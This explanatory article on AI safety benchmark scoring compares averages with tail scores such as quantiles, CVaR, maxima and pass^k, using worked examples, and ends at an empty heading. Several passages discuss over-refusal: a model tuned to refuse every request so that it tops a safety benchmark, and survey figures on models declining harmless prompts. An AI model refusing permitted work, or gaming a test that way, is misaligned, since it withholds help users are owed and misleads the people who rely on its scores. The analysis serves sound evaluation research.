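# Worst-case and tail scores in AI safety benchmarks, and whether aggregate checks reveal their trade-offs

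## What a safety benchmark measures and what an average hides

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often, and sometimes how badly, an AI model produces harmful output. Most of these benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts ordinary tests of accuracy, fluency and reasoning with safety tests for toxic language, bias, falsehood and weakness under attack.

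The headline result of a safety benchmark is usually an average over many outputs. An average describes typical behaviour well, but for a product with millions of users, the outputs that matter most for safety are often untypical, such as the one answer in ten thousand that gives working instructions for a weapon, or the one topic on which an otherwise safe model gives unsafe answers. The tail is the worst few per cent of outcomes, and a tail score is any summary that depends only or mainly on them. Does adding a tail score to a benchmark show failures that the average hides? And if a developer tunes a model to do well on that score, does an aggregate check (a test computed over the whole benchmark at once) show what got worse as a result?

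### The parts of a benchmark

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium. The benchmark starts with a written standard that defines twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified health or legal advice. Contractors wrote prompts for each category. The model under test answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer violates the standard. In any benchmark, the judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is harmful and how badly. MLCommons combines the verdicts of several language models and has people recheck a small share. The summary score is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. MLCommons converts this into a grade, from "Poor" for a model with at least three times as many violations as a reference system up to "Excellent"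 for one with violations in at most 0.1% of its answers.

AILuminate's judge returns only pass or fail, so a marginal violation counts as much as a severe one. Most safety benchmarks rank models by pass-fail frequencies, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). Some use a finer scale. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which compares five safety test suites, has a judge score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and its summary reports the shares of harmful, safe and ambiguous answers separately.

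StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that the major AI providers forbid, goes further. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a judge model record whether the tested model refused, and rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing its answer was. They rescale the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and compute

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

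An answer that complies and is rated 4 for specificity (0.75 after rescaling) and 3 for how convincing it is (0.5) scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0. Even with graded scores, an average mixes severity with frequency. Over 1,000 answers, a mean harm score of 0.05 could come from 50 answers with full, usable instructions at 1.0 each, or from 200 vague hints at 0.25 each.

Judges also make mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues think are the largest source of error in their results. They designed their judge to miss few violations, but as a result it raises many false alarms. False alarms distort the results more when real failures are rare. If 10 answers in 10,000 are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms, ten times the number of harmful answers.

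### Why outputs vary

Some prompts are more likely than others to draw out a harmful answer. The same prompt can also produce different answers, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. Each prompt therefore has a per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that the judge counts the model's answer to that prompt as a failure. If a model answers one prompt 200 times and the judge fails 4 of the answers, the estimated failure probability is 2%.

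The probability of a harmful answer can vary greatly between prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability for the StrongREJECT prompts, counting an answer as harmful when the judge scored it 0.75 or more. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had a failure probability of about one in a million. Another model then reworded the question 25 times, with no attempt at trickery, and the estimate for the worst rewording was 19%.

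Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With $A$ for the score of an answer and $x$ for the prompt,

$$\operatorname{Var}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}[A \mid x]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}[A \mid x]\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variance between prompts, and the second is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Testers can shrink the second term, but not the first, by collecting many answers per prompt and averaging them.

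Equal averages can hide differences in how much results vary on a single question and from one question to another. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports a case from capability testing in which a set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Results on the table task varied less on a single question, but more from question to question, than results on the fallacy task.

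An average can hide differences that matter especially for safety. Suppose two models take a benchmark of 1,000 prompts with pass-fail scores. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B never fails on 980 of them and fails half the time on the other 20, so both models have an average failure rate of 1%.

| Per-prompt failure probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 1% |
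| 95th percentile | 1% | 0% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 50% |
| Worst prompt | 1% | 50% |
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Variance within prompts | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| Total variance | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The mean is the sum of the 1,000 probabilities divided by 1,000. The distribution is which values occur and how often; for Model B it is 0% on 98% of prompts and 50% on the remaining 2%. A quantile is the value that a stated share of outcomes does not exceed, and a percentile is a quantile with that share in per cent. Model B's 99th percentile is 50% because the model fails half the time on the 990th prompt, counting from the safest. Its 95th percentile is 0%, which looks better than Model A's, so a tail score taken at slightly too low a percentile does not reflect the weak prompts at all. The failure probability on the worst prompt is a worst-case score, the limiting case of a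 tail score.

A slice is a subset of prompts that the testers choose in advance, such as one harm category. If the benchmark has ten categories of 100 prompts and all 20 weak prompts are in one of them, Model B fails 10% of the time in that category and never in the other nine.

An aggregate check uses all 1,000 prompts together. Comparing the two models' means is one such check, and it shows no difference here. Comparing their distributions of per-prompt failure probabilities would show the difference immediately, but measuring those probabilities takes more than one answer per prompt. With only one, each model has roughly 990 passes and 10 failures, and no statistic computed from the scores alone can reliably tell the models apart. Ten answers per prompt are enough in this example. About 19 of Model B's 20 weak prompts would fail three times or more, while the chance that even one of Model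 A's 1,000 prompts does so is about one in nine.

All of this requires the individual results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from nine countries and the European Union, mainly on capability tests. It accepts summary statistics for headline comparisons but calls them insufficient on their own, and it recommends that testers keep full logs of inputs, outputs and the judge's assessments.

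### How little a low mean rules out

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) shows with a short construction how many bad prompts a low mean can conceal, and uses it to motivate a training method that limits the share of badly affected prompts. The paper studies how fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, can damage the model's safety. Let $Z \geq 0$ be the damage on a randomly chosen prompt, $\mu$ a bound on its mean, $\tau > \mu$ the threshold beyond which damage is unacceptable, and $\alpha$ a share of the prompts. If $\alpha\tau < \mu$, the damage can be distributed so that the mean stays at or below $\mu$ while a share $\alpha$ of the prompts exceeds $\tau$.

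The pattern has zero damage everywhere except on a share $\alpha$ of the prompts, where the damage is $\tau + \eta$ for a small positive number $\eta$. The mean is then $\alpha(\tau + \eta)$. Because $\alpha\tau$ is below $\mu$, a small enough $\eta$ keeps the mean within the bound.

The same argument works for harm scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the testers require a mean of at most 0.05 and consider any score above 0.8 unacceptable. If 940 of 1,000 prompts score 0 and the other 60 score 0.83, the mean is $0.06 \times 0.83 = 0.0498$, so the model passes even though 6% of the prompts have unacceptable scores.

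The mean does impose one limit. If a share $s$ of the prompts scores $\tau$ or more, those prompts alone contribute at least $s\tau$ to the mean, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So $s$ is at most the mean divided by $\tau$. This is Markov's inequality:

$$P(Z \ge \tau) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\tau}$$

In the example the ceiling is $0.05 / 0.8 = 6.25\%$. The construction can come arbitrarily close to this ceiling, so nobody can derive a tighter limit from the mean alone. Testers would have to require a mean of at most 0.00008 to guarantee that no more than one prompt in 10,000 scores 0.8 or above. The mean puts almost no limit on the single worst score. If one prompt in 1,000 has the maximum score of 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.001, the same 0.1% that earns AILuminate's top grade.

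Markov's inequality also requires scores that are never negative. The change in a model's harm score after tuning can be negative, so gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. If 900 prompts improve by 0.1 and 100 get worse by 0.9, the mean change is zero. The average-based constraint that Entesari and Fazlyab criticise uses these signed changes. Their proposition assumes damage of zero or more, so it makes the constraint look stronger than it is.

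The construction proves only that such patterns are possible, but the same paper's measurements include a mild case in a real model. Entesari and Fazlyab gave each model 700 harmful prompts and had a classifier assign every answer a probability of being harmful. Their headline figure is the share of answers above 0.4. For Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, safety training lowered that share from 43.0% to 35.0% but raised the 90th percentile of the probabilities, where the worst tenth of answers begins, from 0.707 to 0.738. A difference of 0.03 in one model could easily be noise, and the classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful doesn't measure how harmful it is. In the other two models, the headline share and the reported quantile both rose.

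### A model that refuses everything

Developers often know how a benchmark works, so a model may do well because someone tuned it to pass. The simplest case is a model that refuses every request. On StrongREJECT it scores 0, the best possible score, on every prompt, so its mean, 99th percentile and worst-prompt scores are all 0. No summary of these scores can reveal that the model is useless because it also refuses harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen program on a laptop.

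Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023), an early test for it, treats some over-refusal as a reasonable trade-off if the model becomes significantly safer on unsafe prompts. Current models show something like this trade-off. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless borderline prompts. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 2.5% of those about unethical behaviour. One would expect a correlation like this across models if safety training caused the refusals, but the correlation does not establish that it did.

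Whether an aggregate check catches the model that refuses everything depends on the mix of prompts. It can't if all the prompts are harmful. Suppose the testers add 50 harmless prompts to 1,000 harmful ones and count every appropriate reaction as a pass. The model that refuses everything passes 1,000 of 1,050, or 95.2%, and still beats a helpful model that answers all 50 harmless prompts but fails on 6% of the harmful ones (94.3%). With equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, its pass rate drops to 50%, which makes the problem obvious. Its pass rate on the harmless prompts alone would be 0% under either mix, but testers would measure that slice separately only because they already know to look for over-refusal. Tuning for a subtler tail score may damage something for which nobody has defined a slice, and then only the aggregate checks could reveal it.

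## Scoring the severity of the worst outputs

When a judge grades severity, testers can summarise the most harmful end of the scores in several ways, and two reasonable tail scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### What each score depends on

A quantile score, such as the 95th percentile of the harm scores, depends on how many outputs exceed a given level of harm, but not on how far they exceed it. In finance, the same measure is called value at risk (VaR). Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that the largest loss can grow a great deal without changing VaR. They also think this is sometimes an advantage, because a score that leaves out the extremes is more stable when those extremes are poorly estimated.

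Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst X% of outcomes, for a chosen X. CVaR95 is the average harm of the worst 5% of outputs, so it rises if any of them becomes more harmful. Changes to the other 95% don't affect it unless they move an output into the worst 5%.

The maximum is the single worst harm score. It is the same whether one output reaches that level or half of them do.

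A worst-group score is the lowest safety result among named groups of prompts, such as harm categories. It detects a weakness concentrated in one group. For example, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) covered ten safety domains. Cohere's Command R had the lowest overall share of safe responses, 52.4%, but reached 90.9% on misinformation. If the domains count equally, it averaged only about 48% on the other nine. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a softer version, the average of the worst one, three or five sub-tasks.

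Each group's result is usually an average, so it can hide a severe output just as an average over the whole benchmark can. Which group scores worst also depends on whether testers count failures or grade their severity. Among the seven risk categories in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers (18.27%) but the highest rate of violations that gave highly actionable help (13.28%).

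### Two models, opposite rankings

Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts. Model A has a harm score of 0.05 on 95 of them and 0.25 on the other five. Model B has 0.01 on 95 and 1.0 on five. The last two rows of the table assume five categories of 20 prompts each.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.060 | 0.0595 | B, barely |
| 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.01 | B |
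| CVaR95 (average of the worst five) | 0.25 | 1.0 | A |
| Maximum | 0.25 | 1.0 | A |
| Worst category, if all five bad prompts share one | 0.10 | 0.26 | A |
| Worst category, if each has one bad prompt | 0.060 | 0.0595 | B, barely |

Most people would probably consider B the more dangerous model, but it scores better than A on both the mean and the 95% quantile. The quantile again just misses the bad outputs. At 96% it would be 0.25 for A and 1.0 for B, which would reverse the ranking. The worst-category score depends entirely on how the testers defined the categories.

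Collecting more prompts does not stabilize the quantile in a case like this. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that when the quantile sits exactly on a gap in the distribution, the sample quantile can keep jumping between the two sides of the gap however large the sample grows, while the average of the worst share settles on one value. If exactly 5% of a large population of prompts had a harm score of 1.0 with Model B, a random test of 1,000 prompts would contain more than 50 such prompts nearly half the time. The 95% quantile would be 1.0 in those tests and 0.01 in the rest.

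### How to calculate CVaR

Let $\alpha$ be the level (0.95 for CVaR95) and $X_{(1)} \le \dots \le X_{(n)}$ the sorted harm scores of $n$ outputs. If $n(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number, CVaR is the plain average of that many worst scores:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)} \sum_{i > n\alpha} X_{(i)}$$

If the tail does not contain a whole number of outputs, the output on the boundary counts in part. In an example from Sarykalin and colleagues, the worst 5/12 of six equally likely losses is two and a half losses, so the two largest get full weight and the third largest gets half.

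The second formula goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, a paper from 2000. This variational form defines CVaR as the smallest value of an expression with a free threshold $c$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{c} \left\{ c + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - c,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

With $c = 0.05$ for Model A, 5% of the outputs exceed the threshold by 0.20, so the average excess across all outputs is 0.01. Multiplying by 20 and adding $c$ gives $0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25$, as before. No other threshold gives a lower total. Raising $c$ slightly increases the first term by the amount of the rise and lowers the second by 20 times that amount, multiplied by the share of outputs above $c$. Raising $c$ therefore lowers the total while more than 5% of outputs lie above it, and stops doing so at the 95% quantile.

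This version needs no sorting and works with standard optimisation methods, so it is also used in research on training models to avoid their worst outputs. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to keep the toxicity of a language model's worst outputs below a limit as the data change.

A third definition, which is common, takes the mean of all scores at or above the quantile. With continuous scores this equals CVaR, but ties can make it badly wrong. In the two-model example, Model B's 95% quantile is 0.01, and all 100 of its outputs score 0.01 or more, so this definition gives the ordinary mean of the whole benchmark, 0.0595. For Model A it gives 0.060, so B is ahead again. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) calls this quantity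 "lower CVaR" and proves that it never exceeds the true CVaR. The difference matters in practice because safety benchmarks normally have ties, as judges often choose from a handful of grades.

Mathematicians call a risk score coherent if it meets four conditions, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR meets them all. Applied to harm scores, the conditions are:

- If one model is at least as harmful as another on every prompt, its risk score is at least as high.
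- Adding a constant to every harm score adds the same constant to the risk score.
- Doubling every harm score doubles the risk score.
- The risk score of two harms added together is no more than the sum of their separate risk scores.

A quantile fails the last condition. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, four produce answers with a privacy harm of 1, four others produce answers with a bias harm of 1, and the rest are harmless. The 95% quantile is 0 for each harm type but 1 for the total, because eight prompts have harmful answers. A report with one quantile per harm type would contain only zeros. CVaR95 is 0.8 for each type and 1.0 for the total, so reporting it for each type would reveal both harms.

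The mean and the maximum are coherent too, so coherence alone is not a reason to choose CVaR over them. Both are special cases of CVaR, which equals the mean at level 0 and the maximum at a high enough level (99% is enough with 100 outputs).

### SHARP, a benchmark built on CVaR

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) ranks eleven language models by the CVaR95 of social harm and argues that evaluations centred on the mean largely miss worst-case harm. Each model gave one answer to each of 901 socially sensitive prompts from BEATS, an earlier bias test by the same team. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged the answers without being told which model had written them.

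The judges' ratings produce four scores between 0 and 1 for every answer. Bias covers prejudiced content about social groups, and fairness covers unequal treatment of groups within the answer. Ethics includes value conflicts, cultural insensitivity and exclusion, and epistemic reliability concerns unsound claims. For each dimension, Abhishek and colleagues combine the three judges with a formula that lands between their average and their highest rating. They then add up the four dimensions $h_i$ as a cumulative log-risk:

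$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln\left(1 - h_i + 10^{-6}\right)$$

They also calculate an "any-harm" score, $1 - \prod_i (1 - h_i)$, which would be the probability of at least one harm if the four scores were independent probabilities. They are not, and the paper treats both the any-harm score and the log-risk as rough rankings of harm. The any-harm score saturates because it cannot exceed 1. An answer with 0.5 on all four dimensions scores 0.94 and one with 0.9 on all four scores 0.9999, while their log-risks are 2.8 and 9.2.

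The table gives the results, with 95% intervals for CVaR95 in brackets. Abhishek and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 901 prompts at random from their set, with repeats allowed, recalculated every score, and did this 10,000 times.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR95 of log-risk | CVaR95 of any-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 [1.31, 2.00] | 0.772 |
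| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 [3.15, 3.83] | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 [3.30, 4.25] | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 [3.48, 4.27] | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 [3.34, 4.67] | 0.967 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 [4.07, 4.94] | 0.984 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 [4.95, 5.61] | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 [5.11, 6.49] | 0.994 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 [5.28, 6.88] | 0.995 |
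| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 [6.65, 9.33] | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 [6.89, 10.17] | 0.998 |

These numbers do not support the claim that the mean misses tail harm, at least not for ranking models. Sorting by the mean gives the same order as sorting by CVaR95, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap second and third place. Their intervals overlap on both scores. (Overlap alone does not prove that two models are equal, as the paper itself points out.)

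According to the paper's abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. In the table, however, every pair of models whose CVaR95 differs by a factor of two also has means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The paper's main illustration compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large, whose CVaR95 is more than three times as high and whose means are more than eight times as high.

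The paper also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a "decision flip", a case in which the tail score changes which model looks safer. But they rank seventh and eighth on both scores, so their order doesn't change. The bootstrap interval for the difference in their CVaR95 runs from −0.23 to 1.25, which includes zero.

Removing a judge can change the ranking more than switching from the mean to CVaR95 does. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the tested models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best score by a wide margin. Abhishek and colleagues repeated the ranking without each judge in turn. Removing either of those two changed the order of three of the 55 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the original ranking), while switching from the mean to CVaR95 changes the order of only one. Removing GPT-5.1 changed nothing. The study has no human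 ratings to show which set of judges is more accurate.

SHARP makes a better case for tail scores in its results on the kind of harm. For Llama 3.1 405B, epistemic unreliability has the highest average of the four dimensions (0.40, against 0.31 for bias). But on the model's worst 5% of prompts, bias contributes 39% of the log-risk and epistemic unreliability 19%. A developer who looked only at the averages might well work on the wrong problem. But the scoring rules may explain part of this difference. Explicit or intersectional bias can multiply the bias score by up to 1.5, with the result capped at 1, so this score can reach the top of the scale more easily than the others. The logarithm then gives values near 1 by far the most weight.

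In other comparisons, tail and average scores do rank models differently. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) cites work by Nitsure and colleagues in which ranking models by CVaR gave a different order from ranking them by average win rate, on toxicity benchmarks among others. One plausible reason this result differs from SHARP's is that a win rate discards severity, whereas SHARP's mean averages severity scores, so a few terrible answers raise it. If so, adding a tail score should help most where the headline number is a pass-fail rate, as it is in most safety benchmarks.

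### Whether a severity scale can support an average

An average of severity scores is only meaningful if the distances between grades reflect differences in severity. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates potential harm to users from 1 to 7. Grade 1 is negligible, 2 includes a small financial loss, 4 a substantial financial strain, 6 serious injury or bankruptcy, and 7 death or permanent disability. Averaging these grades treats the step from negligible harm to a small loss as equal to the step from serious injury to death.

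Suppose one model's worst five outputs have grades 7, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another's all have grade 4. The first model has the lower CVaR, 3.0 against 4.0, even though one of its answers could kill someone. If each grade counted ten times as much as the one below, the first model's CVaR would be about 200 times higher than the second's. Quantiles and maxima avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the grades. Changing how much each grade counts, without changing their order, cannot change which model scores higher.

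*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists the rarity of severity-weighted scoring as a limitation of tests for AI agents. SHARP converts ratings from 1 to 10 into equal steps between 0 and 1, then stretches the top of the scale with a logarithm, and both choices affect its CVaR.

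How much the scale matters is visible in a study of factual errors, which are not the same as safety failures but raise the same measurement problem. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded answers from 21 open models to 10,000 questions on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabrication) in half-point steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers 58.6% of the time, but the number of errors fell off much more slowly with severity for DeepSeek-V3.2. With language models as judges, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had nearly equal error rates and clearly different severity slopes. (A higher count of 85 relies on human ratings of only about 35 answers per model.)

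This is good evidence that an error rate can hide differences in severity. But when Wang merged the nine grades into seven or five, the ranking of models by severity slope changed considerably, with rank correlations to the original of 0.43 and 0.16 respectively. In a manual check, a third of the judges' verdicts at grade 2.0 were too severe.

A scale with a ceiling can also distort estimates of how heavy a tail is. Zhou studied the tail index, which measures how slowly a tail thins out, using toxicity scores between 0 and 1 from an automatic classifier. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the scores in the worst 1% were bunched above 0.9. On the original scale, all four tested models seemed to have very heavy tails, with an index of 0.9 to 1.2 for the worst 5%. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no ceiling, the index for the worst 1% was between −0.18 and 0, which indicates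 a light tail.

### How many outputs a tail score rests on

With one answer per prompt, a CVaR at level $\alpha$ on $n$ prompts averages about the worst $n(1-\alpha)$ outputs. SHARP's CVaR95 therefore uses $901 \times 0.05 \approx 45$ of its 901 prompts. (The exact count is 46, because SHARP includes every output at or above the quantile. Log-risks rarely tie at the threshold, so this definition makes little difference here.) A CVaR99 on the same data would use nine answers, and a CVaR95 on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts would use about 16.

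CVaR95 is estimated less precisely than the mean. For Llama 3.1 405B, the bootstrap interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate for CVaR95, compared with about 7% for the mean. A single answer can also change CVaR95 substantially. If one dimension of an answer already in the tail went from 0.9 to 1.0, the answer's log-risk would rise by 11.5 and the model's CVaR95 by about 0.26. That is almost as large as the 0.28 gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only two models that swap places.

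Even these intervals understate the total uncertainty. They account for which prompts happen to be in the test, but not for errors that the judges share or for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. Because answers vary, the "worst 5%" can mean the worst prompts or the worst answers. SHARP takes the worst prompts, with one answer each. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the worst share of the possible answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. By this second definition, a model that gives a maximally harmful answer to every prompt 5% of the time has a CVaR95 of 1.0.

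Detecting a change in the shape of the tail takes far more data. Zhou first tested whether adding noise to the inputs of a small Qwen model changes its tail index, using 2,000 prompts per condition, which left 100 outputs in the worst 5%. The index appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard check of the fit found no problem. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009, so the apparent rise came from having too few tail outputs. By Zhou's calculation, detecting a difference of 0.10 reliably takes at least 1,570 tail outputs per condition, or about 31,000 prompts. This minimum doesn't apply to CVaR, which is easier to estimate than the shape of a tail.

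The maximum depends on a single output and, unlike the other scores, is biased by test size because it can only rise as the test grows. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 draws a maximally harmful answer from a model. A random test of 100 prompts has a 1% chance of including such a prompt, a test of 1,000 has a 10% chance, and a test of 10,000 has a 63% chance. The same model therefore tends to look worse on a larger test, so maxima are comparable only between models that received the same number of prompts and gave the same number of answers to each.

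Worst-group scores have a milder form of the same bias. If a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of ten categories, and the test has 100 prompts per category, the worst category will show between eight and nine failures on average, just by chance. Splitting the same 1,000 prompts into more, smaller categories makes the worst category's observed failure rate even higher.

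## Scoring whether a model fails when asked again

A test with one answer per prompt can't show what a second try would have produced, and in practice models do receive the same request repeatedly. Thousands of people ask nearly the same question, an attacker can resend a refused request until the model complies, and a company may run the same task every night. Several scores therefore summarise $k$ answers to the same prompt.

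### Three scores for k attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. OpenAI made it standard with its 2021 paper on Codex, a code-writing model. It suits programming, where a developer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works.

Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced it to test AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. An agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but succeeded all eight times on fewer than 25% when each task was run eight times. In a safety test, a success is an answer that the judge accepts, so $1 - \text{pass}^k$ is the chance that someone who sends the same harmful request $k$ times gets at least one harmful answer.

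Suppose testers collect $n$ answers to a prompt and the judge accepts $c$ of them. The standard estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The first formula is the share of all groups of $k$ answers in which every answer passed. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and the answers are independent, every answer in a given group passes with probability $p^k$, so the share is an unbiased estimate, meaning it is correct on average. The more obvious estimate, $(c/n)^k$, is too high on average because taking a power makes lucky runs raise it more than unlucky runs lower it. With five successes in six attempts and $k = 4$, the unbiased estimate is $5/15 = 0.33$ and the obvious one is 0.48. The formula needs at least $k$ answers, so estimating pass^100 requires at least 100 answers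 per prompt.

Worst-of-k is the version for graded scores. It is the expected lowest score among $k$ answers to the same prompt, where a higher score means a better answer. (With harm scores, one would take the highest instead.) For sorted scores $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$, the unbiased estimate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, s_{(i)}$$

Worst-of-k is the average of the lowest scores across all groups of k answers, so each score is weighted by the share of groups in which it is the lowest. For example, four answers with scores of 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 form six pairs. The lowest score is 0.3 in three pairs and 0.8 in the other three, so worst-of-2 is 0.55, while the mean of the four scores is 0.70. If every score is 0 or 1, worst-of-k equals pass^k, the share of groups in which every answer scores 1.

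OpenAI used worst-of-k, which it called worst-at-k, in its 2025 HealthBench test. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each should contain or avoid. A judge model checks each reply against these criteria. OpenAI's o3 averaged 60% and the older GPT-4o 32%. On worst-at-k, measured up to $k = 16$, newer models stayed well ahead of GPT-4o, but their scores also fell substantially as $k$ grew. A patient normally sees one reply, not the worst of 16, so worst-at-k scores are more informative about what happens to the unluckiest users than about typical care.

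### Two models that fail 1% of the time

Suppose Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. Model B always fails on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model has failed at least once.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
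| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% |

Model A is much worse if an attacker wants one particular thing and can keep asking, because 100 attempts at any request are more likely than not to succeed at least once. Repeating a request to Model B doesn't help, because it either answers the first time or never does. An attacker who can change the request has better prospects with Model B, since rewording may turn a safe prompt into one that gets a harmful answer, as it did with the StrongREJECT question about xenophobia.

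Model B is worse for a user who asks one of the prompts it fails on. If it gives dangerous advice about a certain drug interaction, it does so every time, so asking again only makes the advice look more certain. With Model A, a user could ask three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the failure rate from 1% to about 0.03% if the answers are independent and easy to compare. But Model B's failures are easier for a developer to find and fix, because one answer to each prompt reveals every failure in the test set.

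The two models are equally bad for a service that answers a broad mix of requests once each, because both produce about 1,000 failures per 100,000 requests.

People often estimate reliability under repetition by raising the average success rate to the power $k$. For Model B, that gives $0.99^{100} = 37\%$, but the true pass^100 is 99%. The calculation treats the benchmark as if every prompt had the average success probability. If prompt $i$ has success probability $p_i$, the correct benchmark score is the average of the individual powers, and for $N$ prompts

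$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^k$$

The two sides are equal (for $k$ above 1) only if all the prompts have the same success probability, by Jensen's inequality. The error can be large. In the *τ-bench* example, $0.61^8$ is about 2%, less than a tenth of the measured figure.

Failure rates can differ widely between real prompts. *BrainBench* (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 commonsense questions, asking each question several times. Every model got three of the questions wrong in every run and ten others right in every run. Some of these extremes were in the same category, so even category averages would have hidden them.

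Raising a model's accuracy to the power $k$ is reasonable when the $k$ attempts are at different tasks, drawn independently from the same mix as the benchmark. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96–98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step jobs. If each step succeeds independently 97% of the time and one mistake ruins the job, a 23-step job fails slightly more than half the time. But if every job includes the same weak step, the failures will be concentrated in the jobs that need it many times.

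### Humanity's First Exam

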